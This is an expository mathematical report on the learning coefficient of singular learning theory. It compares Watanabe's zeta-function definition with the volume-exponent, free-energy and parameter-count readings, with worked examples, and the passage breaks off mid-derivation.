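# The learning coefficient read as a volume exponent, a free-energy term and a parameter count: what the informal accounts get right and wrong

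## What is the learning coefficient, and why is it usually explained without its definition?

The learning coefficient, λ, is a positive number that measures how complex a statistical model is relative to the data it has to describe. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Classical statistics measures complexity by half the number of parameters, d/2. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with λ, which is often much smaller. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

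Watanabe defines the learning coefficient, λ, using the poles of a complex function. Most newcomers, many of them AI researchers, first meet λ as the rate at which a certain volume shrinks, as a term in a formula for comparing models, or as half an effective number of parameters.

### Data, model, prior and loss

The theory starts with n observations X₁, …, Xₙ drawn independently from an unknown distribution q(x). A statistician proposes a model p(x|w), which is a family of probability distributions with one member for each parameter vector w = (w₁, …, w_d) in a closed and bounded set W. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. Before seeing any data, the statistician also chooses a prior φ(w), which is a probability density on W.

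Bayes' rule combines prior and data into the posterior, the updated density over parameters:

p(w | X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) · p(X₁|w) ··· p(Xₙ|w) / Z_n

The denominator Z_n is the integral of the numerator over W. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, and it is the probability density that the model and prior together assign to the whole data set. Its negative logarithm, F_n = −log Z_n, is the free energy, which is lower when the model and prior predicted the data better. The name comes from physics. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the correspondence line by line, with the posterior as the equilibrium state of a physical system and the marginal likelihood as its partition function.

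This report uses two losses. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the n observations. The expected loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity under q. For regression with Gaussian noise of fixed size, both equal the mean squared error up to a scale and a constant, so they are close to what engineers minimise when they train a network.

Let w₀ be a parameter at which the expected loss is lowest. The excess loss is then

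K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀),

which is zero on the set W₀ of optimal parameters and positive everywhere else. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The learning coefficient describes K near W₀. It is therefore a property of the expected loss, which nobody observes directly, and only indirectly of any particular training set.

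### Regular and singular models

Whether λ differs from d/2 depends on the Fisher information matrix, a d × d table that measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in w. Its entries are averages of products of the first derivatives of log p(x|w). If the matrix is invertible, every small change in w alters the distribution to first order.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular.

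A normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1 is regular because different means give different distributions and the Fisher information equals 1 at every w. The excess loss is (w − w₀)²/2, which has its only minimum at the true mean w₀.

One example of a singular model is a network with a single hidden unit that predicts y = a·tanh(bx) plus Gaussian noise. Suppose the true y is noise alone. Every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so W₀ consists of two lines that cross at the origin. On the line a = 0, changing b doesn't affect the prediction, so the Fisher matrix has a row of zeros. The same is true of changing a on the line b = 0. Near the origin, K is approximately a constant times a²b², with no quadratic part. The two lines have zero area in the parameter plane, but the posterior concentrates around them as data accumulate.

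This is normal for models with layers or hidden variables. Watanabe's list of singular models includes neural networks, normal mixtures, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and reduced-rank regression.

### Why the classical formula needs an invertible matrix

For regular models, statisticians have a standard approximation to the free energy, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

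F_n ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Here ŵ is the parameter with the lowest empirical loss. The first term measures how well ŵ fits the data, and the second adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter.

The charge comes from a Gaussian integral. Close to ŵ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

n·L_n(w) ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ),

where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When the model can reproduce q, J approaches the Fisher matrix as n grows. The first-order term is missing because ŵ is a minimum. The marginal likelihood then becomes the integral of a bell curve in d dimensions, which equals

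e^(−n·L_n(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det J)^(−1/2).

The negative logarithm of this expression is the BIC plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. Each of the d directions contributes a width proportional to n^(−1/2), which adds ½ log n to the negative logarithm.

If J is not invertible, its determinant is zero and the last factor is infinite. The quadratic expansion is flat in at least one direction, so the posterior's width there depends on higher powers of w, or on where the prior ends. That width need not shrink like n^(−1/2), so the ½ log n penalty for that direction is no longer justified. For the one-unit network, the quadratic expansion at the origin is flat in both directions.

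### Watanabe's definition

To handle every such case with one tool, Watanabe uses the zeta function of the excess loss:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where z is a complex number and the integral runs over W. He credits the function to the Soviet mathematician Israel Gel'fand. When the real part of z is positive, the integral is finite. When it is negative, K(w)^z blows up on the optimal set and the integral may diverge. If K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it around every point, there is still exactly one way to extend ζ to the whole complex plane as a function that is smooth except at isolated poles. A pole is a point z₀ near which the function grows like 1/(z − z₀)^m, and the whole number m is its order. All the poles of ζ are negative rational numbers.

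The learning coefficient λ is minus the largest pole, and the multiplicity m is the order of that pole. Watanabe (2009), *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, and Imai (2019), *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, both give this definition.

One parameter is enough to see it work. Let K(w) = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with the uniform prior φ = ½. By symmetry,

ζ(z) = ½ ∫₋₁¹ |w|^(2z) dw = ∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z + 1).

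The integral converges only when the real part of z exceeds −½, but the fraction on the right is defined everywhere except at z = −½. This is its only pole, of order 1, so λ = ½ and m = 1. Since d = 1 here, this agrees with the general result that λ = d/2 and m = 1 for every regular model whose prior is positive at an optimal parameter inside W.

For the singular case K = a²b² on a square, the double integral is the product of two copies of the integral above, so ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)² and the pole at −½ now has order 2. So λ is still ½, although there are two parameters and d/2 would be 1. For bounded inputs that are not all zero, the excess loss of the one-unit network lies between two constant multiples of a²b² on that square, so it has the same λ by a comparison rule in Watanabe's 2024 review.

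An equivalent definition avoids complex numbers. The integral of K(w)^(−s) φ(w) is finite for s < λ and infinite for s ≥ λ. When more prior mass lies close to the optimal set, the integral diverges at a smaller s, so λ is smaller.

The formula for ζ shows that λ depends on both K and φ, and therefore on the unknown distribution q, so a network architecture does not have a learning coefficient of its own. The choice of prior can matter a good deal. Jeffreys' prior, a traditional "objective" choice that is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is degenerate, raises λ to at least d/2 in singular models. The formula also shows that applying the same change of variables to K and φ leaves the integral, and therefore λ, unchanged.

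Calculating λ in harder cases also relies on this invariance. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of powers of the coordinates times a nonzero factor, and the zeta function then splits much as it did for a²b². Watanabe's 1999 conference paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* does this for a network with two tanh units and four parameters when the true function is zero. In the new coordinates K behaves like u₁²u₂⁶u₃², and the change of variables multiplies the prior by |u₁u₂³u₃|. Each coordinate contributes a pole at −(q + 1)/p, where p is its power in K and q is its power in the factor multiplying the prior. The candidates for λ are therefore 2/2, 4/6 and 2/2, and the smallest gives λ = 2/3, compared with d/2 = 2. The arithmetic is short, but finding the coordinates is hard, and nobody has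 done it for most models of practical interest.

### How λ reaches its readers

The learning coefficient λ has three informal readings. In the volume reading, the prior mass V(ε) of the parameters with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, up to a logarithmic factor. In the free-energy reading, λ log n replaces the (d/2) log n term in the BIC. In the counting reading, 2λ is the number of parameters that matter.

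Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that until a few years ago the field consisted mostly of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, chiefly in Japan. That changed around 2023, when AI alignment researchers took up the theory as a possible way to study how structure forms inside networks during training. They needed introductions, and the ones they wrote put the informal readings first.

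Liam Carroll's series "Distilling Singular Learning Theory" is the most explicit about its choice of definition. The first post, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, derives the BIC, shows where the derivation uses the invertible matrix, and then defines λ as the exponent of the near-optimal volume. The zeta function appears only in an appendix, under the heading "The other definition of the RLCT". Carroll calls the volume definition the most intuitive and notes that starting with it reverses the order of Watanabe's 2009 textbook.

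Jesse Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* also begins with the BIC and its failure. Hoogland warns against the common numerical fix of adding a small constant to the second-derivative matrix to make it invertible, because the flat directions are the informative part. Hoogland then introduces λ as the "effective dimensionality" near a singularity and places it in the free-energy formula, without using the zeta function, before discussing why networks generalise.

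The presentation passed from these posts into the research literature. The 2023 post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, by Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, built on Carroll's series and on a technical paper by Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei. The expanded version of that paper, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; presented at AISTATS in 2025), reprints the post's picture of shrinking volumes. Its main text defines the coefficient near a chosen minimum by volume and leaves the zeta function to two appendices. *Math for AI Safety*, Levine's September 2026 invitation to professional mathematicians, went further. It states that λ "is defined by volume growth", describes resolution of singularities as one way to compute it, and omits the zeta function.

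On the podcast, Murfet's short answer was to explain the learning coefficient as a parameter count. He said that if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of D′ squares, the coefficient is D′/2, but immediately added, "That's not how it's defined".

The stated reasons for this order concern the audience. Carroll wanted to convey intuition. Lau and colleagues say they moved the theory to appendices so that people with different levels of background could follow at their own pace, and Wei's web page for *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) describes the earlier version as the one "emphasising the mathematics". There is probably a practical reason too. Lau and colleagues wanted to estimate λ in networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimator comes from the free-energy formula, so it does not require locating a pole. Levine's mathematical readers would not be put off by a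 meromorphic function, but volume growth is the shortest route to the theorem he wants to state.

Watanabe also uses starting points other than the pole. In the 1999 paper, he introduces λ as the coefficient of log n in the averaged free energy, then identifies it with the largest pole in a second theorem. In the 2012 paper, he defines it by the formula obtained from resolution of singularities. Any of these descriptions can be the starting point, provided that a proof connects it to the others. The volume definition depends on such a proof because Lau and colleagues begin it by asserting that a unique exponent λ and a whole number m exist for which the volume follows the stated law. For an arbitrary function K, there may be no such exponent.

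## Does the shrinking volume of good parameters define the same number?

It does for the models that Watanabe's theory covers. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, the prior mass V(ε) of the parameters with excess loss below ε obeys

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and λ and m are the numbers that Watanabe reads off the largest pole of the zeta function. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, and logarithms are natural unless a base is given. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, also writes the exponent as a limit, λ = lim log V(ε)/log ε, and calls it a generalised dimension of the optimal set.

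*Patterning* (2026) also introduces λ through the volume, citing Theorem 7.1 of Watanabe's 2009 textbook. Calculus is enough to find the pole if a volume obeys the law, but proving that the volume obeys it requires a major theorem of algebraic geometry.

### Four volumes worked out by hand

The table gives lengths and areas. Dividing them by 2 for the interval or by 4 for the square gives their prior mass under a uniform prior, which changes only c.

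| Excess loss K | Parameter set | Length or area where K < ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | [−1, 1]² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w⁴ | [−1, 1] | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | [−1, 1]² | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | [−1, 1]² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

The first region is a disc of radius √ε, and the second is the interval where |w| < ε^(1/4).

For w₁²w₂⁴, in the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, the condition K < ε becomes w₁w₂² < √ε. When w₂ is below ε^(1/4), w₁ can take any value up to 1, which gives an area of ε^(1/4). For larger w₂, w₁ must stay below √ε/w₂², and integrating this bound adds an area of ε^(1/4) − √ε. The four quarters together give the formula in the table.

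The same steps work for w₁²w₂², where the condition is w₁w₂ < √ε. The first piece has area √ε. The second piece runs along one arm of the cross, and the logarithm comes from its area, which is the integral of √ε/w₂ from √ε to 1, or ½√ε log(1/ε). Levine uses the same example and gives the order of magnitude of the area.

The losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero exactly on the two axes, but their exponents are 1/2 and 1/4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same point with a pair of losses that share a zero set. Knowing the optimal set is therefore not enough to find λ, which also depends on how fast the loss rises away from that set.

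The loss w₁²w₂⁴ arises in a small neural network. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to the power r, so the network computes b·a^r·x^r. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r) and λ = 1/(2r), which is 1/4 for r = 2. If the true function is a nonzero multiple of x^r that the network can represent with parameters in the interior of its parameter set, λ is 1/2.

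### From the volume to the pole

The zeta function is the average of K(w)^z over the prior. That average can be computed by grouping parameters according to their excess loss instead of their position. The prior mass with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is dV(ε), so

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ ε^z dV(ε).

This step is only a regrouping, and it doesn't require K to be analytic or even continuous. Watanabe calls the derivative of V the state density, and the right-hand side is the Mellin transform of that density, which is closely related to the Laplace transform.

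Suppose that K never exceeds 1 and that V(ε) = ε^λ exactly. Then dV = λε^(λ−1) dε, and

ζ(z) = λ ∫₀¹ ε^(z+λ−1) dε = λ/(z + λ).

For real z, the integral converges when z > −λ, and the fraction has a simple pole at −λ. If the volume also contains a logarithmic factor, the substitution t = log(1/ε) gives

∫₀¹ ε^(z+λ−1) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) dε = ∫₀^∞ t^(m−1) e^(−(z+λ)t) dt = (m−1)!/(z + λ)^m.

Each extra power of the logarithm raises the order of the pole by one.

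The behaviour near −λ is the same even if V follows the law only in the limit, because only small ε can make the integral diverge. Integration by parts gives the leading term, cλ(m−1)!/(z + λ)^m. For w₁²w₂² with the uniform prior, c = ½, λ = ½ and m = 2, so the leading term is ¼/(z + ½)², which equals 1/(2z + 1)², the zeta function already found for this loss by direct integration.

The reverse step, from the pole to the volume, can fail. One example is a staircase version of w², with K(w) = 4^(−k) whenever |w| lies between 2^(−k−1) and 2^(−k). Its zeta function under the uniform prior is a geometric series with sum ½/(1 − 2^(−2z−1)). The largest real pole is at −½ and has order 1, as for w². But V(ε)/√ε keeps oscillating between ½ and 1 as ε shrinks, so V(ε) does not approach c√ε for any constant c. The oscillation comes from infinitely many non-real poles with real part −½, each of which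 contributes an oscillating term to the volume.

Analytic losses don't have this problem because all their poles are real. Watanabe inverts the Mellin transform, which turns a pole of order m at −λ into a term ε^(λ−1)(log 1/ε)^(m−1) in the state density. He then integrates the density to get the volume law.

### The logarithm hides in a fitted exponent

A natural way to measure the exponent is to plot log V against log ε and take the slope. For w₁²w₂² the slope at tolerance ε is

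½ − 1/(2 + log 1/ε).

The slope is about 0.437 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.466 at ε = 10⁻¹², although λ is exactly 0.5. It comes within 0.01 of λ only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The curve is so nearly straight over any practical range that a linear fit would look good despite giving the wrong slope. For w₁²w₂⁴, which has m = 1, the slope at ε = 10⁻⁶ is already 0.246, and λ is 0.25.

Watanabe's limit converges even more slowly because it also contains the constant c. For w₁²w₂² with the uniform prior, log V/log ε is about 0.350 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.402 at 10⁻¹². Comparing the volumes at two tolerances removes c:

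λ = lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a,

for any fixed positive a other than 1.

Carroll's post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* originally gave an incorrect ratio formula of this kind. A reader, Leon Lang, worked it out by hand, got 2/log a, and questioned the formula. Carroll posted a correction with an extra factor of 2 in front of the limit. The corrected formula gives 2λ, the effective dimension in the post's title, but Carroll's comment equates it to λ. For example, if K = w⁴, the ratio V(aε)/V(ε) is a^(1/4), so the corrected formula gives 1/2, while λ is 1/4.

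### Extra bits for half the error

Lau and colleagues read the exponent as an amount of information. It takes log₂(1/p) bits to single out a region that occupies a fraction p of a space. If B is a ball around a minimum, singling out the near-optimal parameters inside it therefore takes

−log₂(V(ε)/Vol(B))

bits. This number grows without limit as ε shrinks, so on its own it says little about the minimum. The cost of halving the tolerance is more useful. When m = 1 and ε is small,

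log₂(V(ε)/V(ε/2)) ≈ log₂(2^λ) = λ.

In other words, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

In a regular model with d parameters, halving the error takes d/2 bits, because halving a quadratic loss narrows the region by a factor of √2 in each direction, or half a bit per parameter. For w⁴, halving the error takes a quarter of a bit, so one bit reduces the error sixteenfold. For w₁²w₂², halving an error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 0.438 bits, and this number rises towards 0.5 as the error shrinks.

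*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the same calculation and describes λ as a kind of fractional dimension, since V(ε) scales like the volume of a λ-dimensional cube with side ε. Here ε is a loss, and in an ordinary quadratic bowl a loss of ε corresponds to a distance of about √ε. A cube with side √ε needs dimension 2λ to have the same volume, which is why some authors call λ the dimension and others 2λ.

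### A change of coordinates alters c but leaves λ alone

The total number of bits depends on how the model is parameterized. If K = w² and we replace w with u = w/10, the loss becomes 100u², and the length of the near-optimal interval falls from 2√ε to 0.2√ε. The constant c is ten times smaller, but the exponent is still ½.

Lau and colleagues prove the general statement. Suppose that u is a smooth function of w and w is a smooth function of u. The Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map stretches volume, then lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂ on a small enough neighbourhood. If V is the near-optimal volume in the old coordinates and Ṽ the volume in the new ones,

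c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

Constant factors don't change the exponent of ε or of its logarithm, so λ and m are the same in both coordinate systems. Lau and colleagues point out that the argument works only in the limit, because the volume at any fixed ε depends on the coordinates.

In a network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of rescaling undermines measures of flatness based on second derivatives. It does not affect the theoretical λ, but it can change the constant c, which matters when comparing the sizes of basins.

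The map and its inverse must both be smooth for the exponent to stay the same. The map w = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. Substituting u³ for w turns the loss w² into u⁶, whose near-optimal interval has length 2ε^(1/6), so the exponent appears to drop from 1/2 to 1/6. Changing the density along with the loss restores the exponent to 1/2. A uniform density in w becomes 3u² in u, so the interval |u| < ε^(1/6) has mass 2√ε.

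### Smooth losses that break the law

For an arbitrary loss, the exponent may not exist or may be useless. Let K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0. This function is infinitely differentiable, but all its derivatives at zero are zero. Its Taylor series there is therefore identically zero and doesn't represent K, so K isn't analytic.

The condition K < ε means |w| < (log 1/ε)^(−1/2). On [−1, 1], for ε below 1/e, this gives

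V(ε) = 2(log 1/ε)^(−1/2),

which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. Watanabe's limit gives an exponent of zero. About 27% of the parameters in the interval have an excess loss below 10⁻⁶, and about 19% still have one below 10⁻¹². The zeta function under the uniform prior is the integral of exp(−z/w²) from 0 to 1, which diverges for every negative z. Near z = 0 it behaves like 1 − √(πz). The square root produces a branch point, a kind of singularity that isn't a pole, so Watanabe's definition has no pole from which to read λ.

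Adding a well-behaved direction makes the failure less extreme. For K = w₁² + exp(−1/w₂²), the near-optimal area is approximately 4√ε (log 1/ε)^(−1/2). The exponent is now a sensible 1/2, but matching the logarithm would require m = ½, and the order of a pole must be a whole number. This loss belongs to a family of functions studied in *Non-polar singularities of local zeta functions in some smooth case* (2018), which shows that their zeta functions can have singularities other than poles. *Meromorphy of local zeta functions in smooth model cases* (Kamimoto and Nose, 2019) contrasts this with the analytic case, where poles are the only singularities.

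Networks with tanh units, Gaussian noise and bounded inputs have analytic losses, so the law applies to them. ReLU has a corner at zero, so for ReLU networks analyticity is an extra assumption that may not hold for a given input distribution. Watanabe notes that the theory still holds if K is an analytic function times a positive factor that isn't analytic. Carroll thinks the results likely extend further under suitable conditions.

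### What Hironaka's theorem adds

The law is easiest to prove when K is a monomial, meaning a product of powers of the parameters. Let K = w₁^(p₁) ··· w_d^(p_d), with every power positive and each parameter uniform between 0 and 1. Define tⱼ = log(1/wⱼ). If wⱼ is uniform, then tⱼ has the exponential distribution with rate 1, the standard model of a random waiting time. Taking logarithms turns K < ε into

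p₁t₁ + ··· + p_d t_d > log(1/ε).

V(ε) is therefore the probability that d independent waits add up to more than log(1/ε). The wait pⱼtⱼ has rate 1/pⱼ, so the chance that it alone exceeds T is e^(−T/pⱼ). When T is large, the wait with the lowest rate, λ = minⱼ 1/pⱼ, dominates the total, and the probability that the total exceeds T falls like e^(−λT). If m waits tie for the lowest rate, the total can be split among them in many ways, which multiplies the probability by a factor of order T^(m−1). With T = log(1/ε), V(ε) scales as ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

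If the density of wⱼ is proportional to wⱼ^(hⱼ) instead of uniform, the rate becomes (hⱼ + 1)/pⱼ. So λ is the smallest of these rates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The zeta function gives the same rule for monomials, but this derivation doesn't need complex numbers. For the table's first monomial, w₁²w₂⁴, the rates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. For the second, w₁²w₂², both rates are 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm.

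Few excess losses are monomials, and even w₁² + w₂² isn't one. A commenter on Carroll's post asked what change of coordinates would put this loss into the required form. In polar coordinates, the loss is r² and the area element is r dr dθ, so p = 2, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the disc calculation. Polar coordinates aren't invertible at the origin, where every angle θ describes the same point. The factor r in the area element accounts for this, just as 3u² did for the map w = u³.

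For every analytic K that isn't identically zero, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees coordinates around each optimal parameter in which both K and the Jacobian determinant are monomials times nonzero factors. The map from these coordinates to the parameters is one-to-one away from the optimal set, but it may send many points to the same optimal parameter. Because W is closed and bounded, finitely many coordinate patches cover the optimal set. V(ε) is then a finite sum of monomial volumes, and the patches with the smallest exponent dominate. The nonzero factors affect only c.

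This proves that an exponent exists, which the volume definition assumed. The exponent is positive because hⱼ + 1 is at least 1, and it is rational because hⱼ and pⱼ are whole numbers. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d because it counts tied coordinates. A picture of a shrinking region doesn't show any of these properties. Lau and colleagues credit Hironaka's theorem for the result that λ is rational.

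### Computing λ exactly

The volume definition isn't a practical way to compute λ in many dimensions. A regular model with 20 parameters has λ = 10, so at a tolerance of 10⁻³ the near-optimal fraction is on the order of 10⁻³⁰, ignoring the constant c, and random draws from the prior would almost never land in that region. Resolution reduces the problem to comparing a few ratios, provided that someone can find the coordinates.

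Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, reported that programs for resolving singularities existed but that statistical problems were too big for them. Lin instead read λ off the Newton polyhedron, a shape built from the exponents that appear in a polynomial. This gives the exact value of λ when the polynomial meets a nondegeneracy condition, and an upper bound otherwise.

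The bound can miss because terms cancel. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, study small networks with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and a true function of zero. For their one-layer network, the excess loss is comparable to

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴.

The quadratic part of the loss vanishes along the line θ₂ = −θ₁, where only the fourth powers remain. With the new coordinate s = θ₁ + θ₂, the loss behaves like s² + θ₁⁴. The near-optimal region is roughly a box with width √ε in s and ε^(1/4) in θ₁, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The lowest powers of θ₁ and θ₂ are both quadratic, so looking only at them would wrongly suggest λ = 1.

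Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues automate this search for better coordinates. Their algorithm is the first deterministic one to find the exact local λ at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It uses the Newton polygon, the two-dimensional version of Lin's shape. When the polygon shows a cancellation, the algorithm substitutes a new coordinate and tries again. A method from the 1970s works the same way but can run forever on some polynomials. The new algorithm has a proven step limit that depends only on the polynomial's degree in each variable.

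They also computed λ for deeper versions of the network that reuse the same weights in every layer and square the values between layers. For two to five layers, λ is 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. We would expect this pattern if the loss with L layers behaved like the one-layer loss raised to the power 1 + 2 + ··· + 2^(L−1), because raising the loss to the power N divides the volume exponent by N. The one-layer calculation took about 0.05 seconds and the five-layer one about 220 seconds. The calculations for some networks with higher activation powers did not finish within an hour.

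These exact values provide a check on the sampling method that researchers use for large networks. With one fixed group of settings, the sampler returned 0.677 instead of the exact 0.75 for one layer, and 0.006 instead of about 0.024 for five layers. The exact algorithm can't replace sampling in large networks, because it handles only two parameters and needs a loss that can be replaced by a polynomial. With more parameters, exact values are available only for families that mathematicians have worked out one by one, such as mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks.

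## How does a volume exponent become a term in the free energy?

The marginal likelihood Z_n is the average, over the prior, of the probability each parameter gives the data. Parameters with low loss dominate the average, so its size depends on how much prior mass lies near the optimal set. If the loss is the expected loss, the term λ log n in the free energy can be derived from the volume exponent λ using only calculus. The actual posterior uses the empirical loss, and deriving the same term then requires a theorem of Watanabe's and a condition that can fail.

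### The calculation with the expected loss

Replace the empirical loss by the expected loss and factor out its lowest value. What remains is

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

For any K ≥ 0, the number e^(−nK) equals n times the integral of e^(−nt) from t = K to infinity. Insert this into Z(n) and integrate over the parameters first. A parameter contributes at level t only if its excess loss is below t, and the prior mass of such parameters is V(t). So

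Z(n) = n ∫₀^∞ e^(−nt) V(t) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds,

where the second form uses s = nt. The first integral is the Laplace transform of the near-optimal volume. Now insert the volume law, V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1). The logarithm becomes log n − log s, and log s is negligible beside log n when n is large. This gives

Z(n) ≈ c · Γ(λ+1) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions: Γ(k+1) = k! for whole k. Taking the negative logarithm,

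−log Z(n) = λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log(c·Γ(λ+1)) + a term that tends to zero.

The volume exponent becomes the coefficient of log n, and the constant c, which depends on the parameterization, becomes a term that doesn't grow with n.

For K = w₁²w₂² with the uniform prior on the square, λ = ½, m = 2 and c = ½. At n = 10,000, λ log n is 4.61. Subtracting log log n, which is 2.22, and adding the constant, 0.81, gives 3.20, compared with 3.01 from the exact integral. The log log term cancels nearly half of the leading term, so leaving it out matters when m exceeds 1. Lau and colleagues write the free energy near a minimum as n times the loss plus λ log n, with a remainder smaller than log log n, which is correct only for m = 1.

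The law for Z(n) also implies the volume law, with the same λ and m. This follows from a classical theorem of Jovan Karamata, which applies because V(ε) never decreases as ε grows.

### How finely n data points resolve the loss

The weight e^(−nK) is close to 1 when K is far below 1/n, 0.37 at K = 1/n, and 0.00005 at K = 10/n. With n data points, a parameter whose excess loss is well below 1/n is therefore barely distinguishable from an optimal one, and a parameter whose excess loss is well above 1/n is nearly ruled out. So Z(n) is roughly the prior mass of the parameters with excess loss below 1/n, and setting ε = 1/n in the volume law gives n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). When m = 1, doubling n halves this threshold and increases −log Z(n) by about λ bits.

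This picture gets the dependence on n right, but its constant factor can be far off. The ratio of Z(n) to V(1/n) tends to Γ(λ+1), which is 0.89 for λ = ½. For a regular model with 20 parameters, λ is 10 and the ratio is 10!, or about 3.6 million, so −log Z(n) is about 15 lower than −log V(1/n). The ratio is this large because, when λ is large, the volume grows so fast with the tolerance that most of the weight in Z(n) comes from parameters with an excess loss near λ/n, well above 1/n. More exactly, under the weights e^(−nK), the distribution of nK approaches a gamma distribution with mean λ and standard deviation √λ.

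### Noise of the same size as the signal

The actual marginal likelihood is

Z_n = e^(−nL_n(w₀)) ∫ e^(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) is the empirical excess loss. It is the average over the data of the log density ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w), whose expected value is K(w). Unlike K, K_n can be negative, because a finite sample may happen to favour w over w₀.

At any fixed w, K_n(w) approaches K(w) as the data accumulate, but this alone doesn't justify replacing K_n with K in the exponent. The exponent contains nK_n, a sum of n random terms with mean nK and standard deviation √(n Var(f)). When the model can reproduce q, Var(f) is close to 2K near the optimal set. This is because e^(−f) then averages to exactly 1, so K is also the average of f + e^(−f) − 1, which is about f²/2 when f is small.

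So nK_n is nK give or take √(2nK). At K = 100/n this is 100 ± 14, and the noise is a modest correction. At K = 1/n, in the region that determines Z_n, it is 1 ± 1.4, and the noise is as large as the signal. More data does not change this, because the region shrinks as n grows.

A normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1 shows what the noise does in a regular model. Let the true mean be 0 and let ξ be the sum of the data divided by √n, which is a standard normal variable. Then

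nK_n(w) = nw²/2 − √n·wξ = ½(√n·w − ξ)² − ½ξ².

The noise moves the minimum of nL_n by ξ/√n, which is comparable to the width of the posterior, and lowers its value by ½ξ², but does not change the posterior's shape. Relative to nL_n(w₀), the free energy is therefore ½ log n − ½ξ² plus a constant, and the size of the random term does not depend on n.

### Making the noise finite at the optimal set

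To extend this to singular models, Watanabe measures the noise in units of √K:

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w).

Suppose for the moment that |ξ_n| stays below some number B at every parameter. The product √(nK)·|ξ_n| is at most half of nK + ξ_n², an inequality that appears in a proof by Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. Hence

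½nK − ½B² ≤ nK_n ≤ (3/2)nK + ½B².

The integral in Z_n then lies between e^(−B²/2)·Z(3n/2) and e^(B²/2)·Z(n/2). The first calculation applies to both bounds. Replacing n by n/2 changes λ log n by only λ log 2, so both bounds have the same λ log n and log log n terms. The noise therefore affects only the bounded remainder.

What remains is to find B, and on the optimal set ξ_n has the form 0/0. Take a normal distribution in the plane with unknown mean (w₁, w₂), unit variance and true mean at the origin, so that K = (w₁² + w₂²)/2. In polar coordinates,

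ξ_n = √2 (ξ₁ cos θ + ξ₂ sin θ),

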